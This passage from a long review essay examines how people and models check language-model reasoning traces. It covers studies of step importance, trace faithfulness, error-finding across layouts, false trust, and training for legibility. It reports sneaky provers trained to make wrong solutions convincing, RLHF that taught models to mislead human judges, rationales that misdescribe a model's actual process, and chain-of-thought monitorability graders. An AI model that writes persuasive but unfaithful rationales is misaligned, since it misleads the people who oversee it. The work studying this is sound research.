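Here *s* is the prompt and all earlier steps, and *a* is the step in question. V(*s*) is the probability that the model reaches the same answer as in the original trace if it continues from *s*. Q(*s*, *a*) is that probability if it continues from *s* followed by *a*.

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities by repeated sampling. They cut the trace at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. With 50 samples, a true probability of 50% could easily come out as 40% or 60%. They therefore pooled the estimates from neighbouring steps, and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

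Their main example comes from a competition geometry problem. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps look like routine self-checking. The general remark did not change the probability of the final answer. The remark about point A led the model to a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

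Du and colleagues then tested whether readers could find the consequential steps from the text, using language models as the readers instead of people. Some were "judges", which received only instructions to rate the steps, and others were "critics", which the researchers had trained on thousands of measured examples. The task is difficult because fewer than 2% of the steps in the main set of traces were consequential.

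Untrained judges ranked the steps poorly. The best one scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Training helped, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the achievable maximum of about 61%. In traces that ended in a correct answer, only 8–16% were, against a maximum of 72%.

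Part of this difference may arise because, in traces that ended in a wrong answer, the consequential step was often the one in which the model stated its final answer, which is easy to find. Du and colleagues consider correct traces more interesting because their consequential steps are the ones where the model discovers how to solve the problem. People might spot those steps better than the critics did, but nobody has run the same test with people, and the results of Levy and colleagues are not encouraging.

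A step can have a low advantage even if the model used it. Suppose a language model is working out the alien's lunch and is certain to write "so it is windy" after reading that the alien is coughing. Writing the sentence doesn't change the probability of the answer, because the model was going to write it anyway, but the answer may still depend on it. Du and colleagues accept this and treat advantage as a measure of where the outcome was decided, not of which steps were logically necessary.

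Measuring advantage also adds to the hint tests by showing whether any step in a trace affected the answer. On 100 questions about whether the author of a story was in the wrong, 58% of a small model's traces contained at least one consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt included a hint. With the hint, the answer was mostly settled before the model began to write, so a trace that mentioned the hint might still contain no step that affected the answer. Similarly, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that in larger reasoning models, steps written after the model had settled on its answer had limited influence on it.

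### Correct traces and correct answers

One could check only whether the trace is correct, without asking which steps mattered. If models reason by means of their traces, correct traces should usually lead to correct answers. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems.

The researchers used questions that break into two parts so that they could score traces automatically. For example, a question might ask where a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. The trace must include the relation between the two periods ("during") and the relevant fact, quoted from a list. They trained small language models on such questions, some with correct traces and some with deliberately wrong ones, but always with the right final answer.

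The 28% figure should be treated with caution because the body of the paper does not show how it was calculated and the results vary greatly between datasets. Bhambri and colleagues found correct traces before wrong answers in up to 52% of cases on the questions about overlapping dates, 95% on a set of real search queries and about 6% on a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The models had one to two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and had learned an artificial form of trace, so the figure should not be used as an estimate for large reasoning models.

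Models trained on wrong traces can learn to write a false rationale and then give the right answer. On the questions about dates, Qwen3-1.7B answered 64% correctly after training on wrong traces and 53% after training on correct ones. Correct traces gave better results on the search queries, and on the date questions with a larger model, so wrong traces are not generally better.

In one case, a model quoted a fact about a Royal Air Force college and then correctly answered that a man had worked at the History Museum of Armenia. A consistency check would catch this, because the answer does not follow from the quoted fact. If the model had quoted the fact about the museum, the rationale would have passed the check, but the model might still have found the answer in the same way, without using the quoted fact.

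People also can't use the correctness of an answer to judge whether the trace is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measures of faithfulness with answer correctness across several models and datasets, and found no consistently clear link between them.

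## How well people check the written reasoning of language models

Everyone who applies a decision set correctly reaches the same verdict on an output. Language models usually give their reasons in prose, which is rarely so definite. A model might write: "The alien is coughing, so it is probably windy. A windy weekend calls for something filling. An apple and bread would be a good choice." No stated rule connects a filling meal with apples. Readers have to decide whether that step is reasonable, and two careful readers may disagree.

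Prose also makes the consistency check too easy. A reasoning trace usually ends by stating the answer, so the output nearly always follows from the last line. It is more useful to ask people whether an earlier step contains a mistake (error finding) and whether the answer is right (an answer check). Both tasks require knowledge that the alien experiments deliberately kept out. They also require an answer key, with errors marked or inserted in advance, because the experimenter can no longer work out the right verdict from the rules.

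### Checkability as the test of a useful explanation

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. They are trying to explain *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI system are more accurate together than either is alone. This is a demanding standard. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI system alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In those cases, people could have improved just by agreeing with the system more often.

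A checkable explanation allows a team to do better than that. Suppose the person recognises every correct recommendation, accepts it, and solves the remaining problems unaided. If *a* is the system's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy when working alone, then:

team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In Fok and Weld's example, the system is right 10% of the time and the person 80%, yet the team reaches 82%. If both were right 80% of the time, the team would reach 96%. These figures assume that checking never fails and that the person finds the problems the system gets wrong no harder than the rest, so real gains would be smaller.

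Fok and Weld compare these cases to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can confirm a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. A path drawn through a maze is also quick to check, although a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out. The explanation also has to suit the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit would help very little, while the shortest paths to all three would help a lot.

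Their evidence is a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the team did not achieve this. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation.

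This split is very clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of their decisions could arguably have gone the other way. They count written rationales for questions about long documents as unverifiable in one study, and interactive rationales for a similar task as verifiable in another. Raters who had not seen the results would provide a better test. Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations* nevertheless presents such explanations as a way to reduce overreliance on AI, while warning that measures of this kind can backfire and need testing with actual users.

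The thesis implies that the value of a written reasoning trace depends on the subject and the reader. Someone who knows arithmetic can check a worked solution line by line, but nobody can check a paragraph on why a defendant will reoffend that way, because the outcome is uncertain and hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld also set aside whether people understand the AI system. They argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, since an invented justification will do if it lets the reader confirm the answer. Their thesis therefore supports treating checkability as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't support premise 4, that using a rationale well amounts to understanding the model.

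### Four layouts for the same solutions

The study by Zhou and colleagues is the closest modern counterpart to the alien experiments because it measured both speed and accuracy. The researchers displayed four-to-seven-step solutions to school mathematics problems, each in four layouts. The first was plain text, and the second split the text into steps that readers could move through with buttons. The third looked like computer code, with one operation per line, and the fourth was a graph with arrows from each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

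The 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities. Each checked ten solutions in a single layout. Nine of the ten contained an inserted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or an invented fact.

| Layout | Judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
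| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced set would have needed 18 questions, which they thought would tire people. They could instead have given each person five correct solutions and five of the nine error types, and varied the types between people.

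The main result holds despite the imbalance. The score is 0.9 × the share of errors caught plus 0.1 × the share of correct solutions accepted. To score 85.6%, readers of the graph must have caught at least 84% of the errors, even if they accepted every correct solution. Readers of plain text can have caught at most 82%, even if they rejected every correct solution. Readers of the graph therefore caught more errors. They were also better at identifying the faulty step, which a general tendency to reject solutions would not explain.

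The study provides very little evidence about false alarms, because each person saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgments of correct solutions per layout. A layout that made people doubt every solution would have scored well on this test.

Accuracy varied by 12 percentage points across the layouts, although the reasoning was the same in each. All three interactive layouts scored significantly higher than plain text, but they did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that the graph is the best. Unlike the plain text, all three also showed the problem beside the solution, summarised the important quantities, and gave each quantity its own colour. Any of these features could explain much of the gain. The results are consistent with Lage and colleagues' suggestion about highlighting.

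The evidence on speed is much weaker. No difference in time between any two layouts was significant, although Zhou and colleagues state in their summary that the interactive layouts led to faster responses. Readers of the graph were 7 seconds faster on average than readers of plain text, but the times within each layout had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds. The paper reports a significant overall test for time, but it gives the same test statistic and p-value (13.12 and 0.004) for accuracy and for identifying the faulty step. Three different measures are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors.

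The study also had no group that worked without seeing a model's solution. University students can solve school mathematics problems, so some may have worked out the answer first and then looked for the step where the model went wrong. The comparison shows which layouts help people check a solution, but not whether reading a solution is better than doing the problem oneself, the question Fok and Weld's thesis is about.

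### Six formats and their false alarms

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, varied the reasoning itself as well as its appearance. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-5 in six ways: to answer directly, to reason step by step, to write several separate solutions and take a majority vote, to write a plan and then carry it out, to split the problem into subproblems, and to fill in a general template for that type of problem.

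The problems covered school mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions that require combining several passages. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. They then inserted one error into some of the traces. Fifty people each judged one problem in all six formats, and some of the six traces they saw contained an error.

| Format | Errors noticed | Right step, among those who picked a step | False alarms |
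|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

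Lim and colleagues conclude that plain step-by-step reasoning supports checking best, and that splitting a problem into subproblems produces about 2.7 times as many false alarms. The false alarm counts, 2 in 26 for step-by-step reasoning and 5 in 24 for subproblems, are too small to support that comparison. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. Some of these may also not be false alarms in the usual sense, because the researchers counted readers who answered "I cannot determine" about a correct trace, which is not the same as reporting an error in it.

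These two formats are also close in how often people found the right step. One reader picked the wrong step in the plain format, and two did in the subproblem format. The percentages for this measure leave out readers who missed the error or could not say where it was. If those readers count as failures, the success rate is 21 out of 24 (88%) for the plain format and 19 out of 26 (73%) for the subproblem format.

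The difference was larger between the plain format, where readers picked the right step 21 times out of 22, and the format with a plan, where they did so 12 times out of 21. This gap is very unlikely to be chance. A plan may make an error harder to place, because the same mistake can seem to belong either to the plan or to the step that carries it out. But each format had only six traces with errors, so a few awkwardly inserted errors could have had a large effect. None of the 12 readers who found the right step in the planned solutions chose the type of error that the researchers had recorded, which suggests that those errors were hard to classify.

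Lim and colleagues also inserted errors unevenly. They used all six formats for the mathematics problems and logic puzzles, but only subproblems and templates for the factual questions, because the other formats could not be edited cleanly. The study therefore tested whether people could find errors in answers to factual questions in the subproblem format, but not in the plain format.

People seem not to have relied only on the reasoning, since the table shows that they noticed 25 of the 26 errors in the direct-answer format, which is meant to contain no reasoning. Each person saw the same problem six times, so a wrong answer could stand out because it differed from the answers in the other formats. Many people could also have solved the problem themselves. Errors were easy to notice in every format, so the useful evidence from this study is where people thought the error was.

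#### Agreement about which steps matter

With different problems, Lim and colleagues asked readers which step led most directly to the final answer, and which step introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check. These questions have no official answer, so the researchers measured how far readers agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

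Alpha is 1 when everyone who read the same trace chose the same step, and 0 when they agreed no more than chance would produce, given how often people chose each step overall. Suppose readers choose among four steps, each equally often overall. Two steps picked at random from their answers would then differ 75% of the time. If two readers of the same trace differ only 52.5% of the time, alpha is 1 − 52.5/75 = 0.30.

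That was the alpha for the most important step in the plain format. For the supporting step it was 0.07. In the example with four steps, these values would mean that two readers agreed on the most important step 48% of the time and on the supporting step 30% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement was modest in the other formats too, with alphas from 0.11 to 0.37 for the most important step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step.

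Some of this disagreement probably comes from the questions, since a solution may contain several supporting facts and readers who choose different ones can all be right. The estimates are also rough, because only about five or six people would have read each trace if the problems were shared out evenly. Still, readers of the plain format were the best at finding the faulty step, yet they agreed little on which steps the argument depended on. A reader can notice that 7 × 6 is not 48 without knowing why the solution needs that product. This fits the finding of Levy and colleagues that people could hardly tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. Finding an error is therefore weak evidence that a reader has followed the reasoning as a whole.

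#### Preference and performance

Lim and colleagues also report a mismatch between the formats people prefer and the formats they check well. When asked which format was most helpful overall, 13 people chose the one with a plan, 11 chose plain step-by-step reasoning and 11 chose subproblems. A two-vote lead could easily arise by chance, so it does not show that people preferred the format with a plan.

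The other answers do not support a general mismatch either, because in them people favoured the plain format, with which they performed best. Over eight more specific questions, it received 91 votes in total, against 87 for the plan and 83 for subproblems. On a five-point scale, people also rated it the easiest to understand (4.12) and the one they would rely on most (4.04).

It is safer to conclude that votes for a format were a poor guide to performance than that people prefer the wrong formats. Readers were much worse at finding errors in the format with a plan than in the plain format, yet the two were about equally popular. Sixteen people said that subproblems best helped them evaluate a solution critically and only 6 said so of the plain format, but they did not notice errors more often with subproblems.

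The sample limits both conclusions. Lim and colleagues recruited through announcements in courses taught by the lead researcher. They excluded 14 of the 64 people who started, nearly all because they did not finish. Students who enrol in such courses and complete a long survey may be better than most people at reading technical text.

### Readers who cannot check

The participants in these two studies could probably have solved many of the problems without help, but people often consult a language model because they can't solve a problem themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using questions from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited secondary-school graduates, who would recognise the physics, chemistry and mathematics but usually be unable to solve the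 problems.

Each person judged whether each of eight answers from DeepSeek R1 was correct. The researchers chose four right answers and four wrong ones, but did not insert any errors themselves. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, on top of the basic payment.

There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw the full reasoning trace, and one saw a short summary of the trace. The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was correct, which another model had been told to write. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

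| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", raising acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The paper also concludes that only the two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

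People checked answers about equally well with traces and with two-sided arguments. Their accuracy was almost identical, and so was their sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, setting aside any general tendency to accept (0.57 with traces, 0.54 with two-sided arguments and 0.16 with the answer alone). But two-sided arguments made people more sceptical of wrong answers, while traces made them more willing to accept right ones.

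The paper's main measure is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer. But in their table, false trust is highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided arguments, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. All four figures would be much lower if fewer of the answers had been wrong.

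Few of the differences are statistically reliable, because each group made only about 200 judgments. The two-sided arguments led to higher accuracy than the answer alone (p = 0.032) and lower acceptance of wrong answers than the one-sided arguments (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after correction for the 15 comparisons that the researchers report. They found no significant difference between traces and two-sided arguments in accuracy or in acceptance of right or wrong answers. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that two-sided arguments were the only useful explanation, but too weak to establish how much traces or two-sided arguments help.

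#### What readers may have used instead

People who saw a trace did somewhat better than chance, even though most could not have checked the mathematics. Even those who said they could not solve the problem at all were right 58.9% of the time with a trace, compared with 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with only the answer. Palod and colleagues did not test how the traces helped. Readers may have understood parts of the solution or noticed signs of trouble, such as repeated changes of direction.

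Knowing the subject probably helped more than any explanation. People who said they knew the solution immediately judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 63.6% of the time when they saw a full trace. There were few such cases, so the drop may be due to chance, but it fits Fok and Weld's view that people who can already verify an answer have little need for an explanation.

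Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them understand how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. When asked whether each explanation had helped, they gave one-sided arguments the highest share of positive responses, 83%, compared with 56.5% for traces. But the one-sided arguments had nothing to do with how R1 had reached its answer. A different model wrote them after it was given the answer and told to explain why it was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

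When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Feeling that they understood the reasoning was therefore linked more to accepting the answer than to judging it correctly. That feeling may not have caused the acceptance, because people rated the explanation after deciding, and accepting an answer may make people more likely to say the reasoning made sense.

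The two-sided arguments did not always identify actual mistakes. The argument against one correct answer to a calculus problem listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation, but the model had made none of them. Such a list could make readers more cautious without giving them any evidence about the answer. More caution would explain why people accepted fewer wrong answers, but not why they also accepted more right answers than the answer-only group.

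#### A flawed rationale for a right answer

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a fact-checking study, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a model's answers to simple factual questions, with a sound or a flawed rationale. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt about the reasoning. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. They accepted 96% when the last sentence expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt. Although this sentence contained no evidence, its wording affected acceptance at least as much as an error in the reasoning did.

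The 86% does not necessarily reflect careless reading. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answers no. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic. A reader who knows where Miami is should accept the answer and still object to the reasoning. Sun and colleagues asked whether people accepted the answer, so their result is little evidence of how many people found the error. Some participants said they noticed the conflict and became more wary, even when the answer seemed right.

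### Inserted errors and real ones

Researchers insert errors so that they know where each one is and can put the same error into several formats. But inserted errors are tidier than most real ones. Lim and colleagues made sure that each altered trace contained exactly one intended error that a reader could point to. A high score on such material shows that people can find a local error of that kind, in that format, when they have reason to expect one. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues had very good reason to expect errors, because nine out of ten solutions were wrong.

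To predict how many real errors people would catch, a researcher also needs to know which kinds of error the model makes:

share of errors caught = sum over kinds of error (how common the kind is × how often readers catch it)

The share of errors that readers catch depends on the mix of errors in the test. Zhou and colleagues used their nine types of error in equal numbers, which is convenient for comparing layouts, but there is no reason to expect a model to make them equally often. If readers catch 95% of arithmetic slips and 40% of misread questions, they would catch 67.5% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each. They would catch only 45.5% of a model's real errors if nine out of ten were misread questions and the rest were arithmetic slips.

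Real errors can also be harder to see. If a model misreads a question, it may carry the misreading through every later step, leaving a solution that is consistent and has no arithmetic errors. A reader can catch that mistake only by going back to the question. The best evidence of how well checking will work in use therefore comes from testing readers on the model's own errors, at the rate it makes them. Such a test takes a lot of work, because experts have to find the errors first, and when errors are rare, readers must check many correct traces to see a few wrong ones. The result also goes out of date when a new model makes different mistakes.

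When readers lack the knowledge to check a model's reasoning, their score measures how the text affects their willingness to accept an answer, and whether they are more willing when the answer is right, rather than how well they check. They may do better than chance by noticing that the text sounds hesitant when the answer is wrong. But a developer can change how a model sounds without changing its reasoning, as Sun and colleagues did with a single sentence, and readers who depend on such signs would have no way to tell.

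## Designing and training models for rationales that are easy to check

If people check one model's rationales faster than another's, a developer may want more models like the first. The developer could select the models whose rationales people check fastest, or train a model with a reward for rationales that pass checks. Checking then becomes a goal as well as a measurement, and a measure can stop being informative once someone aims at it (*Goodhart's law*).

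Selecting for quick, successful checks favours clear layouts and the removal of pointless rules. It equally favours leaving out rules that matter, because this also makes checks quicker and more likely to succeed.

### A dropped rule

Suppose a model uses the two rules that lead from coughing at the weekend to fruit and grains, and a third rule that sneezing means vegetables and dairy, whatever else applies. A complete rationale lists all three rules, and a shorter one leaves out the rule about sneezing. Both support an apple and bread for an alien who is coughing at the weekend. An extra line added about four seconds in the 2018 experiments with meals. If people take 30 seconds with the complete rationale and 26 with the short one, and always answer correctly, the short rationale gets the better score.

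A consistency check does not reveal the omission even when the alien is sneezing, which is the case where it should show. The model recommends carrots and cheese, and a person with the short rationale says that this meal does not follow. The check counts that answer as correct because the meal does not follow from the two rules shown, so people using the short rationale still score perfect accuracy.

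The developer could instead ask people to predict the meal and compare their predictions with the model's output. If one alien in 20 sneezes, people with the short rationale will be right 95% of the time. Dividing time by accuracy gives 27.4 seconds for the short rationale and 30 for the complete one, so the short one still scores better. Choosing it would be a mistake if grains made sneezing aliens ill.

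Leaving the rule out is sometimes acceptable. It had no effect on the coughing alien's meal, and many readers would be glad not to read it. But counting the seconds saved doesn't distinguish removing clutter from removing a condition that someone needed to know.

### Searching for models that people use quickly

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues used people's response times to choose between models, instead of a computed proxy such as tree size.

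The method first excludes models that are not accurate enough. In one task, the models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained 500 decision trees with varied settings and considered only those that were at least 80% accurate. The best trees reached about 83%.

Next, people used some of the trees. They saw a tree and the relevant facts about a person, and had to work out what the tree would predict. The timed task was therefore forward simulation, not checking. Each tree's score was the average over several inputs of:

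score = longest time allowed − average response time

Timing people on every tree would have cost too much, so the researchers used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates the response time for an untested tree from the times for similar trees. It also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of:

estimated time − uncertainty

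This rule favours trees that are probably quick to use and trees about which little is known. After each test, the researchers updated the estimates and chose again, for ten rounds.

The participants were machine-learning researchers, seven for the census task and nine for a task about whether mushrooms were poisonous. Average response times fell over the ten rounds, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. Practice may explain some of the fall. To test for this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about two seconds faster, which they considered a small change, though a test on one person is weak evidence.

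The search ended with trees that had few nodes and short paths for the mushroom task, and trees that used few features for the census task. In simulations, the best model by one proxy for interpretability often ranked far down by another. These results are a good reason to test with people instead of penalising the same kind of complexity in every task.

The method also deals with part of the dropped-rule problem. The tree that people read is the model, so removing a rule changes the predictions, and a tree that loses too much accuracy is no longer eligible. But a census tree could misclassify three more people in a hundred than the best tree and still qualify, even if those people all belonged to one small group. The score also doesn't count people's mistakes, so a tree that people misread quickly would have scored well, although participants were more than 85% accurate.

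Neural networks are too large for people to simulate, so Lage and colleagues proposed timing people as they work through a small decision tree fitted to the network's behaviour around one input. Their procedure picks the simplest tree that agrees with the network on at least 90% of nearby test cases, so the tree can omit whatever determines the network's output in the remaining cases. When the network gives most nearby inputs the same output, the procedure fits no tree and gives the network the maximum score, as if people had understood it instantly. The researchers tested this version only in simulations, without human participants.

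### Training a prover against a verifier

Language models made it possible to train for checkability directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model without this goal. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and rewarded only correct final answers to school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

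Their remedy was a game between two models. A large *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* estimates whether each one is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones. The aim is a verifier that accepts correct solutions (*completeness*) and rejects all wrong ones (*soundness*).

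To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgments. People became slower and less accurate as training on correctness alone continued. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they could check the prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

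Two features of the test may have exaggerated the harm from training on correctness alone. The 45-second limit put longer solutions at a disadvantage, even if they were clear. The contractors also had to judge the whole solution, while the answer key seems to have depended only on the final answer. A contractor who rightly rejected bad reasoning behind a correct answer would then have been marked wrong. Such reasoning is probably more common when training rewards only correct answers.

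The sneaky role is a defence against Goodhart's law, because it keeps producing new examples of text that is convincing and wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, the prover eventually learned to do so with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. People's accuracy at judging the solutions did not change significantly over the rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot with ten people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training for human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing to human judges.

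The prover-verifier game does not stop a model from justifying a right answer with a convincing rationale that misdescribes how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this. They distinguish legibility from explainability, and define legibility as what lets someone verify a solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

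Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. They note that the older method might have done better if the model had been allowed to reason before writing its proof.

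Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, which was true of 99.8% of translations. A translation could therefore replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument and still count as faithful. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, which could mean that they were clearer or that they left more out. Kim and Lee did not test the translations with people.

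Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that a cost is unavoidable. They define *language drift* as the distance between a model's output and human language:

drift = average over prompts of KL(human language ‖ model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It becomes very large if the model almost never writes something that people sometimes write. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only correct answers allows unlimited drift, because the reward does not depend on the reasoning text. They also prove that any limit on drift caps the reward a model can earn.

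The second proof establishes less about readability than it seems to, because the drift can grow while the reasoning text stays the same. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, people choose the right one 90% of the time, and the model's reasoning text matches human language exactly. The drift is about 0.14 if the model is right 99% of the time and about 0.60 if it is right 99.99% of the time, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty.

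Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model with human-like reasoning would write wrong arguments followed by right answers, so its words would no longer have their usual meaning. But a model could also write a new and correct argument in plain English. Such an argument would count as drift because people rarely write it, even though they could read it easily.

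Practical evidence gives a better reason than the proof to think that making rationales easy to check reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller report that an early version of DeepSeek's R1 model mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that penalizing this made the traces more readable but reduced performance. The size of the loss probably depends on the task, and the theorem does not estimate it.

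### Replacing the human checker with a model

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so recent work often uses a language model as the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures how much a reasoning model's trace helps a weaker model. The weaker model gets the first few per cent of a trace and tries to finish the problem, then does the same with longer and longer portions. The main score, *transfer utility*, is the weaker model's average accuracy across all the portions.

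Roytburg and colleagues tested 84,396 traces from 12 models on mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for transfer utility. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that the best-performing models write the least helpful traces. However, their overall rankings give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with 12 models. The third and fourth most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third for transfer utility.

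In mathematics, transfer utility predicted how well weak models could check complete traces. A weak model that flagged a trace as wrong was more likely to be right when the trace had high transfer utility. The link was partial for logic puzzles and disappeared for science questions once the researchers controlled for trace length. A science trace may depend on facts that the weak model does not know and cannot work out.

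If transfer utility were used as a training target, a model could score well by stating the answer in the first sentence of its trace, since this helps a weaker model however much of the trace it is given. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second score, which is low if the weaker model's first correct answers cluster at one point in the trace. They also found that rankings were broadly similar after they removed portions that already contained the answer.

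*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. In one example, the task is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an English question, scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

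Scoring coverage separately is a sensible way to address omission, since a trace cannot get full marks just by being short and clear. However, it would not catch the missing rule about sneezing. Coverage depends on what a reader needs to reach this output, and a reader can get from "weekend, coughing" to fruit and grains without that rule. The short rationale therefore has full coverage for that alien, because the missing rule matters only for other aliens.

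All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested scored above 95% on both qualities. The researchers checked the grader on examples they wrote and on traces they deliberately damaged, for instance by encoding the text or deleting paragraphs. The grader reliably gave damaged traces lower scores, but they did not compare its scores with how well people could follow ordinary traces. They advise against using the scores as a training objective, because of Goodhart's law.

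A model used as a checker may follow text that would exhaust a person, or fill in a missing step without noting that it was missing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability affects which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks. A model may also miss errors a person would notice at once. For example, OpenAI's small verifier gave a high rating to a solution in which the prover treated November as having 11 days.

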